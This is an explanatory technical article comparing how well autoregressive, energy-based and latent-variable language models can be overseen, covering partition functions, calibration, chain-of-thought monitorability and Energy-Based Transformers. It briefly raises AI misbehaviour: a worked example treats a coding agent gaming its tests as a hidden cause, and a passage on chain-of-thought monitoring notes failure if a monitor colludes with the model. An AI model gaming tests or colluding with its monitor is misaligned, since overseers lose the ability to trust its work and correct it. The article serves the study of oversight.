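# Oversight of energy-based, latent-variable and autoregressive models compared

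## Three kinds of generative model and what an overseer needs from them

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples like them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are generative models of text. Nearly all of them are autoregressive, meaning they write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Energy-based models instead give a whole answer a single score. Explicit latent-variable models treat a text as the result of hidden causes and give each possible cause a probability.

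Oversight means the ways in which people or other systems detect, understand and correct what a model does. Some researchers believe that energy-based and latent-variable models would be easier to oversee than autoregressive ones. Yann LeCun, for instance, would replace token prediction with planning against explicit objectives. The claim is plausible because a score for a whole answer, or a stated cause, seems like something a person could check. How much this helps depends on which quantities are practical to compute, since each family makes some calculations easier and others harder.

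### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model gives a text x, with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the bar means "given". If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.09. At every step the network scores each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into positive numbers and divides by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. That sum has one term per vocabulary entry and costs little.

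Scoring and sampling are therefore both easy. Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens gives the exact log-probability of the text, and drawing independent samples needs no special method. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) counts this as the major advantage of autoregressive models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out the drawbacks, which are that sampling is slow and its order is fixed, because each token must be generated after the one before it.

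Questions about the reply as a whole are harder. Suppose an overseer wants to know how likely a model is to disclose a password at some point in its reply. The formula gives the probability of any particular reply, but too many possible replies contain a password to add up their probabilities, so the practical method is to sample many replies and count the ones that do. If a disclosure happens once in a million replies, estimating its probability takes millions of samples. The formula also contains no hidden cause that the overseer could ask about. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) describes the autoregressive process as fully observable, meaning that every variable in it is a visible token.

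### Energy-based models

In an energy-based model the network reads a complete text and returns one number, the energy E(x), which is low when the text is a good fit. The probability is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible text. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, put the cost of computing it exactly at the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length.

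An overseer can find out which of two answers an energy-based model favours with little computation, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference in their energies and not on the normalising constant Z. An answer with energy 2 is e³, or about 20, times as probable as one with energy 5. A single energy doesn't determine a probability, since adding 100 to every energy leaves the distribution unchanged. To learn whether the model gives an answer a 90% or a 9% chance, the overseer needs Z, which is hard to compute.

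Sampling also takes a lot of computation. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo: start from some text, propose a small change, and accept or reject it according to the energies. If each proposed change is as likely as its reverse, a change that lowers the energy is always accepted, and one that raises it by 3 is accepted about 5% of the time. After enough steps, the texts follow the model's distribution. Blondel and colleagues note that such samplers are hard to run in parallel and that nobody runs them to convergence in practice, so the samples are not truly independent. The results of a safety test on unconverged samples therefore depend on the sampler as much as on the model. Training by maximum likelihood has the same problem. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that each update lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples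 from the model, which must be drawn first. Most training methods that need less computation replace those samples with something easier to obtain.

Blondel and colleagues prove that autoregressive and energy-based models can in principle express the same distributions, so the two differ in practice in which operations take little compute.

### Latent-variable models

Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, defines latent variables as variables that belong to the model but not to the data. An explicit latent-variable model has a prior p(z), which says how common each hidden cause z is, and a rule p(x | z) for how each cause produces what one observes. The probability of the observation adds up all the ways it could have come about:

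p(x) = sum over z of p(z) · p(x | z)

with an integral in place of the sum when z is continuous.

Take a made-up case in which x is the fact that a coding agent's change edits the test file. The hidden cause z is 1 if the change games the tests and 0 if it is an honest fix. Let p(z=1) be 0.3, and suppose that half of the gaming changes edit the test file but only a tenth of the honest ones do. Then

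p(x) = 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.22.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over causes given the data. The posterior probability of z=1 is 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68, and this is the number an overseer would read. It depends on the model's other numbers being right. With a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same edit would give a posterior of about 0.21.

The sum for p(x) has two terms with one yes-or-no variable and about 10³⁰ with a hundred, which is too many to add up. The exact posterior can't be computed either, because it has p(x) in its denominator. Sampling is still easy, because it only requires drawing a cause from the prior and then a text given that cause.

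The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is the standard way around the sum. One trains a second network, the encoder, to produce an approximate posterior q(z | x), and maximises

ELBO = average of log p(x | z) under q − KL(q(z | x), p(z))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The average rewards causes that explain the data well, and the KL term penalises straying from the prior. The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and Lai and colleagues derive the gap exactly: it is the KL divergence between q and the true posterior. In the example, log p(x) is −1.514. An encoder that answered "50–50" would give an ELBO of −1.585, short by 0.071, and the gap would close only if the encoder answered 0.68. In a large model the overseer reads q and cannot compute the gap, so a confident approximate posterior may be a poor one without any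 visible sign.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same trade-off for models of text. Energy-based models lose efficient sampling, and autoregressive models with added latent variables lose efficient scoring. The table also covers hidden causes.

| Family | Scoring a given text | Drawing a new text | Inferring hidden causes |
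|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Cheap and exact | Cheap, one token at a time | None in the formula |
| Energy-based | Energy cheap, probability expensive | Expensive | Only if the energy includes latent variables, and then usually expensive |
| Explicit latent-variable | Expensive; the ELBO gives a bound | Cheap | Expensive; an encoder approximates the posterior |

The families overlap. An energy function can be defined over both observations and latent variables, and an autoregressive network can model p(x | z) in a latent-variable model.

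### Four properties an overseer could use

The case for the alternatives comes down to four properties, and a design can have one without the others.

A model has inspectable latents if people can tell what its hidden variables stand for, compute or closely approximate their posterior, and see the output change when they change a variable. For example, a reviewer overseeing a coding agent can read the posterior probability of "games the tests" for each code change and hold back those above 0.5.

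Activations, the numbers every neural network computes internally, differ from explicit latent variables. An ordinary activation is a fixed function of the input, with no prior and no rule by which it produces the text, so it has no posterior. Engineers can fit a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and the probe may output 0.68 for "games the tests". That figure comes from a classifier trained afterwards on labelled cases, not from the model's own distribution. An explicit latent variable does have a posterior, so the probability of a given cause is well defined, but the variable need not mean anything to a person. In a variational autoencoder, the best-known model trained with the ELBO, z is typically a vector of unnamed numbers with a bell-shaped prior, and Lai and colleagues list among the known training failures a tendency for the encoder to ignore the latent variables.

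Calibrated likelihoods help an overseer decide which answers to check. A model is calibrated if the claims it gives 80% probability turn out right 80% of the time. A hospital might send every answer below 90% confidence to a doctor and let the rest through, which is safe only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If 60% of the answers in an 80% confidence bin are right, the gap is 0.2. Calibration alone is not enough for triage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. The paper also distinguishes token probabilities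 from the confidence a model states in words and from hedging or refusal, any of which can be well calibrated while the others are not. In addition, the likelihood of a text is the probability that the model would write it, not the probability that it is true.

Controllable sampling means that an operator can add a requirement when the model generates and get outputs that meet it, without retraining. A bank might want its assistant to answer as usual but never to include an account number. Energies suit this because they add:

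E(x) = E_model(x) + w · E_rule(x)

The sum is low only for texts that fit both terms, and w sets how much the rule counts. The sum does not include a partition function. Dai and Du acknowledge that separately trained energies share no common scale, so someone has to choose w, and that the texts that satisfy every term may occupy a small region that is hard for a sampler to find.

The last property is represented goals. A system has this property if people can find the component that scores outcomes as better or worse, and if editing that component changes the system's behaviour to match. For example, the supervisor of an agent that schedules nurses' shifts might want to confirm that the agent penalises overtime, double the penalty, and see overtime fall in the next plan. In energy-based planning, penalties and constraints are terms in a sum, so the supervisor at least knows where to look.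 Anyone can read the instructions in an autoregressive model's prompt, but any tendencies the model learned in training are spread through its weights.

### The standard of comparison

These properties give an alternative design an advantage only if they let an overseer do better than with an autoregressive model equipped with probes, interpretability tools (methods for working out what the parts of a network compute) and a readable chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). Raw next-token probabilities are the wrong baseline, since they would be easy to beat and nobody oversees language models by reading them. Suppose a latent-variable model catches 80% of test-gaming at a given rate of false alarms. If a probe on a comparable autoregressive model catches 85% at the same rate, the new design has gained nothing. If the probe catches 60%, the gain is 20 percentage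 points, which must be weighed against any loss of accuracy and any extra running time or training. A convenient measure of the extra training is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute one design needs to match another.

The baseline is already fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether base models, which have learned only to predict text, were as confident in the meaning of their answers as their accuracy warranted. Nearly all were well calibrated when they answered directly, even at a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often broke this calibration. In mathematics, step-by-step reasoning also broke it, leaving base models underconfident. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) concludes that developers need to preserve the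 calibration base models already have rather than create it. But developers rarely report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. An alternative model may look better calibrated than a post-trained assistant because it has not been post-trained, so a fair test would hold post-training constant.

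The chain of thought is the baseline's most distinctive asset. Its value depends on monitorability, which is how well one can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Neither guarantees that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, which would fail if models moved to reasoning in continuous vectors. Another is that the monitor catches the harm when it appears, which would fail if the monitor colluded with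 the model. The baseline can therefore become harder to oversee, and an alternative that is worse for oversight now might later be better without having improved.

A new architecture can itself make a model harder to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) asked researchers to find out how far non-standard designs degrade monitoring, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how to do this fairly. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, refines a block of many tokens at once. The researchers compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model whose architecture it adapts, by estimating how long a chain of computation each could run without passing through a state that people can read. At first, DiffusionGemma's figure was 28.6 times as high. The researchers then found that they could replace the vectors passed between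 its refinement steps with a few likely tokens at no loss in performance. If those tokens count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. The two models also performed similarly on tests of monitorability. A comparison made before anyone had built tools for the newer design would have made it look much less transparent than it is, so overseers should assess each design with the best tools available for it.

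## Why autoregressive and energy-based models can express the same distributions

In a paper of December 2025, revised in May 2026, Blondel and colleagues proved that energy-based and autoregressive models can express the same distributions if neither has a limit on its size. A fixed rule converts the scores of one into the scores of the other. Without size limits, a model that writes token by token can therefore keep an answer as consistent as an energy-based model, which scores the whole answer at once. An overseer who prefers the energy-based model needs another reason, which could be what networks of realistic size can compute or which quantities people can read and edit.

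### The mapping

Blondel and colleagues work with a reward R, the negative of the energy, so a higher reward means a better fit. A reply then has probability exp(R) / Z. They write R as a sum of immediate rewards r(s, y), one for each token y given the preceding text s. Any R can be split this way, because the last token can receive the whole reward and the others zero.

We can derive the next-token probabilities by working backwards from the end of the reply. Replies that differ only in their last token have the same earlier rewards, which cancel when we compare their probabilities. The last token's probability is therefore proportional to exp(r(s, y)), and its autoregressive score q(s, y), the number the network outputs before normalisation, is its reward.

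One position earlier, a token's probability has to cover every ending that could follow it. Summing over those endings multiplies exp(r(s, y)) by the sum of exp(q) over the possible last tokens. The logarithm of such a sum is the value of a text:

V(s) = log( sum over y of exp(q(s, y)) )

This function, the log-sum-exp, acts as a soft maximum. It always exceeds the highest score, but only slightly when one score stands well above the rest. The same reasoning at every earlier position gives

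q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

where s + y is the text with the new token added. A token's score is thus its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. At the start of the reply, V equals log Z. Multiplying the next-token probabilities exp(q − V) along a reply makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves exp(R) / Z, the probability from the energy-based model.

Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already described autoregressive models as policies whose actions are tokens and whose states are unfinished texts. The newer paper derives the recursion from the chain rule of probability alone.

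The two directions of the mapping differ greatly in cost. To go from autoregressive scores to rewards, one subtracts:

r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s + y)

A transformer that reads a finished reply outputs the scores at all positions in one pass, so the subtractions can run in parallel, and the work is proportional to the reply's length times the vocabulary size. Going from rewards to scores is recursive. The value of the first token depends on the values of all the two-token openings that start with it, and so on until the calculation has covered every complete reply. Training a model on text doesn't require this calculation, because Blondel and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training has the same optimum as maximum-likelihood training of the energy-based model.

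### A two-token example

Take a language with two tokens, a and b, in which every reply has length two. Suppose the rewards are as follows.

| Reply | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0.105 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | 0.105 |
| ba | 2 | 7.389 | 0.776 |
| bb | −2 | 0.135 | 0.014 |

The third column adds up to Z, about 9.52. All the reward comes with the second token, so the first token's immediate reward is zero whether it is a or b. The rewards of the two possible endings also average zero after either first token.

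The values still differ. V(a) is log(1 + 1), or 0.69, and V(b) is log(7.389 + 0.135), or 2.02. The first token is therefore b with probability 7.524 / 9.524, about 0.79. After b, the second token is a with probability 7.389 / 7.524, about 0.98. The product is 0.776, as in the table.

The model prefers b at the first step only because b makes the good ending possible. Next-token prediction is therefore compatible with looking ahead, and an overseer can't assume that a model which writes one token at a time has no tendency towards outcomes many tokens away. Blondel and colleagues argue, against critics who call the training objective short-sighted, that its optimum already takes the future into account and that failures to plan come from the difficulty of reaching that optimum.

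Converting a language model into an energy-based one also gives an overseer little new information. The total reward recovered from the scores is the reply's log-probability, which the autoregressive model already gives, plus a constant for the prompt. The reward of a single token is not well defined. Adding 5 to both scores after b changes no probability, but it lowers the reward recovered for the first b from 0 to −5 and raises the rewards for the second token by 5. Token rewards recovered from a language model would therefore be a poor guide to its goals.

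### Post-training as distillation of an energy function

Developers commonly post-train a language model by reinforcement learning. They raise a reward, such as a learned score for helpfulness or a test of whether code runs, and penalise the KL divergence from the original model, p_ref. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is

average of R(x) under p − KL(p, p_ref)

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns this into

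log Z − KL(p, p*), where p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)) / Z

The first term does not depend on p, so the maximum is at p = p*, where the KL divergence is zero. The distribution p* is an energy-based model with energy −log p_ref(x) − R(x).

The example above illustrates this. Suppose the original model wrote each of the four replies with probability 0.25. Always writing "ba" would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.39, for a total of 0.61. The distribution in the table has an average reward of 1.52 and a penalty of 0.66, for a total of 0.87, which is the highest possible.

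Sampling directly from p* would be slow, so developers train an autoregressive model to approximate it. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe post-training as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) had called this kind of distillation "compiling system 2 into system 1", after the psychological distinction between slow deliberation and fast habit.

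Before distillation, the goal is represented in a separate reward function that people can examine and change. Afterwards, every token score combines the reward with the value of the possible continuations. If the developers in the example decide that "ba" should have a reward of −1, they change one number in the energy function. In the autoregressive model, the probability of starting with b has to fall from 0.79 to 0.20, which takes new training. The distilled model also inherits the flaws of the reward, since an answer that gets a high reward for bad reasons has a low energy and therefore a high probability.

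An overseer who still has the original model can recover some of what distillation hides. At the optimum, the log of p(x) / p_ref(x) equals the reward minus a constant, so the difference in this log ratio between two answers should match the difference in their rewards. For "ba" and "bb", both differences are 4. In a real model, a mismatch would show where training had fallen short of the stated reward or instilled something else, but the check covers only the answers someone thinks to compare.

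### How close the copy comes

The exact mapping treats q and r as unlimited tables, with an entry for every possible text. For networks, Blondel and colleagues prove a bound:

KL(autoregressive model, energy-based model) ≤ 2 · T · ε

Here T is the maximum length of a reply in tokens, and ε is the largest error in any token score after any possible text. The same bound holds with the two models exchanged. The paper also uses an existing theorem to show that some transformer can reach any chosen ε, although the width of its internal vectors has to grow with the vocabulary. This does not establish whether training would find that transformer.

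The guarantee is weak for long replies. With 1,000 tokens and an error of at most 0.01 per score, the KL divergence could be as high as 20, which is enough for the two models to behave quite differently. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 would require errors no larger than 0.00005. These are worst cases, and typical divergences could be far smaller.

The experiments used languages small enough to compute Z exactly, with either eight tokens and texts of length four (4,096 possible texts) or four tokens and texts of length eight (65,536). The researchers trained an energy-based transformer that could attend to the whole text and an autoregressive one that could attend only to what came before. The two models' losses stayed close throughout training and ended at the same value, for networks of both 3,633 and 76,609 parameters. When the researchers applied the mapping, the models' scores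 also converged, except when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one text. In that case the models' probabilities agreed but their scores still differed, so an overseer can see different scores from two models that behave alike.

These results confirm the theorem, but they provide little evidence about which model is better in practice, because computing Z exactly removes the main difficulty of training an energy-based model.

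### What changes when computation is limited

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the autoregressive network's task is harder, since it must learn both the immediate reward and the value of every possible future from the preceding text alone. In 2021, Lin and colleagues showed how hard this can get, using texts that consist of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables. A text is valid only if the values make the formula true. An energy function can check this quickly by substituting the values, but an autoregressive model must choose the first value before the others exist. The correct probability of "true" for that first value is above zero only if some solution begins with "true", and finding out whether one does can be as hard as solving the formula.

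The proof assumes that compact networks cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check (NP is not contained in P/poly), which most computer scientists believe. Under this assumption, no autoregressive model whose size and running time grow only as a fixed power of the text's length can match this distribution, even with more data or training. For a related distribution, such a model cannot even estimate the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. If an overseer ranked texts by such a model's log-probabilities, some invalid text would rank at least as high as a valid one.

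*Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* reaches a similar conclusion from cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A simple program can choose two large primes, multiply them and print the product followed by the primes. A model that writes the same text from left to right, with no memory besides the text, must print the product first and then factor it, although the task would be easy if the primes came first.

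Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models with latent (hidden) text can produce sets of texts that plain autoregressive models and energy-based models of limited size cannot. The latent text adds this power only if it comes before the visible text. A written chain of thought can serve as this latent text. A model that works out the primes in its chain of thought can then print the primes and their product in either order. An explanation written after the answer cannot add this power.

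With any latent variable, the overseer can no longer score outputs efficiently. A model that reasons before it answers still gives an exact likelihood for the reasoning and answer together, but not for the answer alone.

These are worst-case results about texts of growing length. Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether most easily checked sets of texts cause the same problem. In their experiments, purely energy-based models predicted unseen text less well than comparable autoregressive ones, perhaps because of the approximate training method. Multiplying an autoregressive model's probability by a learned correction improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount in every setting they tried, across three datasets.

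### Which oversight advantages survive

Neither family is inherently better calibrated. Two models with the same distribution over texts are equally well calibrated, so any measured difference between the families must come from training or from how well the networks approximate the target distribution. Whether a model's latents can be inspected is a separate question, because very different internal computations can produce the same distribution.

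A compact energy function is easier to read and edit than the equivalent autoregressive model. Dai and Du give the example of an energy that has few parameters and contains only interactions between pairs of variables. The corresponding next-token scores are generally complicated functions of all the preceding text, and they change with the order of generation. One generally can't recover the original energy's parameters from an autoregressive approximation. This advantage depends on the energy being simple, because an energy function that is a large transformer is no easier to read than a language model of the same size.

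Checking an answer can also remain easier than writing one. Suppose an operator has a language model and a quick test for acceptable outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, in some cases no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the outputs of the original model that pass the test. Training can't always build the test fully into the model, so an operator who needs a guarantee should keep the test as a separate component.

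An ordinary language model can write candidates while a separate test rejects the bad ones. The combination is itself an energy-based model, which assigns infinite energy to outputs that fail the test. An overseer can therefore get much of the benefit of an energy-based model without replacing the language model, although rejection becomes slow when few candidates pass.

### Do errors compound token by token?

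In a well-known argument, LeCun (2024) claims that autoregressive generation is unreliable by design. On his slide, each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. He calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025 and added that such models are "not controllable", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If the argument were right, an overseer would have good reason to prefer another design for long tasks.

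The mapping shows that generating text token by token does not by itself make errors compound. If an energy-based model gives 99% of its probability to correct answers, so does its autoregressive equivalent, however long the answers are. Any compounding must come from approximation errors. The bound above allows such compounding. If the target model is practically always right, the bound guarantees only that the autoregressive copy is right with probability at least about exp(−2Tε), which falls exponentially with length, as in LeCun's formula. Whether real models come close to this worst case is an empirical question.

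Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and unrecoverable. The assumption of a constant error rate matters just as much. If the chance of a fatal error at token t were 1/(t + 1)², the probability of a correct answer would level off at one half instead of approaching zero.

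In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the error rate falls for most tokens because the context makes them easier to predict. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If those tokens had a 1% error rate and the rest had no errors, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. A constant share of difficult tokens therefore slows the exponential decline but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the share would have to shrink as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not fitted their model to data.

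The objection that models can recover from errors is stronger for tasks in which only the final result counts. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules this out in its theory of how quality declines by assuming that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together. That assumption is reasonable if the output has to match a reference word for word, but it does not fit a proof or a program that the model can revise before submitting it.

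On long repetitive tasks, where one error makes the whole output wrong, accuracy falls with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors accumulated faster than independent errors would, typically starting at lengths of 10 to 300, far below the models' attention limits. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on tasks such as arithmetic. In most cases they could predict accuracy well from two numbers, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. They attribute the failures to small errors in the attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold. They also found prompts that lowered the error rate, which suggests that at least part of the problem can be fixed without redesigning the models.

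Theory also supports a weaker version of LeCun's claim. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies the case where no model in the available class fits the data exactly. The error from next-token training then exceeds that of the best model in the class by a factor that grows with sequence length. A more robust version of the training keeps this growth roughly linear, and no next-token objective can do better than linear, though a learner with unlimited computation could avoid the growth. Because the factor multiplies the best model's error, it does little harm when that error is tiny. Training can also change while the architecture stays the same. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trained autoregressive models as if they were energy-based and reported fewer problems from models conditioning on their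 own mistakes.

This evidence does not support (1 − e)ⁿ as a general law, though long tasks without any checking remain risky. In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) suggests that leading developers have reduced the error rate simply by using more data and compute, so that models now routinely complete many-step tasks that in 2022 needed a person at nearly every step. It may be more useful for an overseer to compare autoregressive models with and without a checker. A fair test of energy-based models would hold model size, data and compute fixed. Miranda proposes starting by converting a pretrained language model into an energy-based one, since training from scratch would lose the low error rate that developers have already achieved.

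## Energy-Based Transformers and the score they give each prediction

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (July 2025), Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues trained energy-based language models from scratch and tested them. These transformers take a context and a candidate prediction and return an energy, a score that is low when the two fit. Every prediction therefore comes with a score, without the need to train a second model. If low energy reliably meant a good prediction, an overseer could use the score to decide which outputs to trust.

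The language version of the Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) still generates text one token at a time. Its energy scores each next-token prediction given the text so far, so the model lacks the whole-answer score that makes energy-based models attractive in theory.

### How an EBT makes a prediction

An ordinary transformer computes its next-token probabilities in one pass. An EBT starts from random numbers and improves them in steps. If x is the context and ŷ the candidate, each step is

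new ŷ = ŷ − α · (gradient of E(x, ŷ) with respect to ŷ)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so subtracting it moves the candidate towards lower energy, and α sets the step size. For text, the candidate represents a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and repeated steps shift that distribution from noise towards the likely tokens.

Suppose the prediction is a single number and the energy for some context is (ŷ − 3)². Starting from 0 with α = 0.25, the prediction moves to 1.5 after the first step and 2.25 after the second, while the energy falls from 9 to 2.25 to about 0.56.

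Training compares the final prediction with the true one. For text, the loss is the same as in ordinary next-token training. If the true number in the example is 4, the prediction is off by 1.75 after two steps, and the training algorithm must calculate how much each weight contributed to that error. The weights influence the prediction only through the gradients that set the steps, so this calculation requires second-order derivatives (derivatives of derivatives). The computation they require grows only in proportion to the model's size. Unlike maximum-likelihood training, this method doesn't require the partition function or samples from the model.

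A user can use more computation on a prediction by taking more steps, or by running several descents from different random starts and keeping the candidate with the lowest energy. The second method is a form of best-of-N selection, which people usually apply to whole answers with a separate scoring model, but an EBT can apply it to every token.

### Scaling and cost

Gladstone and colleagues compared EBTs with Transformer++, an improved version of the standard transformer. They measured the scaling rate, or how quickly a model's loss falls as one adds data, parameters or another resource. The EBTs' rate was up to 35% higher. The lead was clear for data, batch size and depth, but they describe it as slight for parameters and total computation.

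The models were small, with configurations from 6 million to 708 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The largest experiment took about 1,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The main data-scaling comparison used the 6-million-parameter size. A longer run with 49 million parameters also showed a lead of up to 35%.

Each training step also takes more compute. For a model with N parameters, ordinary training takes about 6N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. An EBT's descent step adds a second backward pass, which brings the total to 10N. The EBT also processes the candidate predictions alongside the observed text, which doubles the total to 20N, or 3.33 times the ordinary amount. With the two descent steps used in most of the scaling experiments, training takes 6.66 times the ordinary amount.

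*Transformers Energized*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an EBT needs about 10 times as many FLOPs as a standard transformer to reach the same perplexity, but that its perplexity improves 3% faster per additional FLOP. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 30 corresponds to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. If both designs follow power laws and the 3% is the difference between their exponents, the EBT would catch up only after training compute had grown by about 34 orders of magnitude. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to outperform standard transformers at the scale of today's large models. The compute results give little support to that expectation, though the data results support it more.

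In a direct comparison, the Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) had higher perplexity on held-out pretraining data but lower perplexity on three of four other test sets.

| Test set | Transformer++ | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BIG-bench elementary mathematics | 79.8 | 72.6 |
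| BIG-bench Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The paper interprets this as a sign that EBTs generalise better to unfamiliar data. The table compares one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. It reports perplexity instead of accuracy because models this small answer few of the questions correctly.

### Gains from extra computation

On these four unfamiliar test sets, taking more steps and selecting the lowest-energy prediction improved the EBT's perplexity by up to 29% over its own quickest prediction. Transformer++ did not improve, because it cannot use more computation on a single token. In practice, language models use extra computation by writing a chain of thought, but models of this size do not benefit from one, so the experiment could not compare the two approaches.

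The researchers trained the models for these tests with four additions: random noise in each step, a random step size, a random number of steps, and a replay buffer, which stores earlier candidates so that training can continue their descent. They then removed each addition in turn and measured the improvement in perplexity on the bracket-matching task.

| Training | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and lowest-energy selection |
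|---|---|---|
| All four additions | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| No random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| No random step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |

Selecting by energy more than doubled the full method's gain. But a model trained without noise gained almost as much with a single descent, so the best result with selection was only 1.5 percentage points better than the best without it. Random step sizes mattered most, and without them the extra computation produced almost no gain.

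### What the energy measures

Randomising the steps matters because the loss depends only on the predictions that the descent reaches, not on the energy's value. In the example above, let the energy be (ŷ − m)², where training can change m. Two steps from 0 lead to 0.75m, so training would set m to 5.33 to reach the true value of 4. The model then predicts correctly after two steps, but the energy is lowest at the wrong number, and a third step makes the prediction worse. A real network could instead avoid the problem by making the energy steeper. Varying the number and size of the steps during training encourages this, because a misplaced minimum can't give the right answer for every combination.

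Many of the scaling experiments used a simpler variant, without any of the four additions that prepare the energy for checking answers. The high scaling rates therefore come largely from that variant. The researchers report that the fuller variant scales at the same rate or faster, but from a worse starting point.

An overseer who compares energies from different prompts faces a further problem, because training doesn't determine whether a constant c(x) has been added to all the energies for a prompt x. The probability p(y | x) of an answer y is exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the total of exp(−E(x, y)) over all answers to that prompt. Adding c(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(−c(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The gradient with respect to the answer doesn't change either, so an EBT would take the same steps, reach the same prediction and have the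 same loss.

For example, suppose two answers have energies of 2 and 5 for one prompt, and 12 and 15 for another. The formula gives the lower-energy answer a probability of 95% in both cases. An overseer who flagged every answer with an energy above 10 would flag both answers to the second prompt and neither answer to the first.

EBT training does not fix the scale of the energy either. Doubling every energy and halving the step size leaves the descent unchanged, so an energy gap of 3 between two answers does not necessarily mean that one is 20 times as likely as the other.

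The energies of the tokens in a long answer do not add up to a meaningful total, because each token has a different context and its energy may therefore include a different constant. An overseer can still calculate the usual log-probability of an answer, because an EBT's final prediction for each token is a normalised distribution. To be useful to the overseer, the energy would have to provide information that the log-probability does not.

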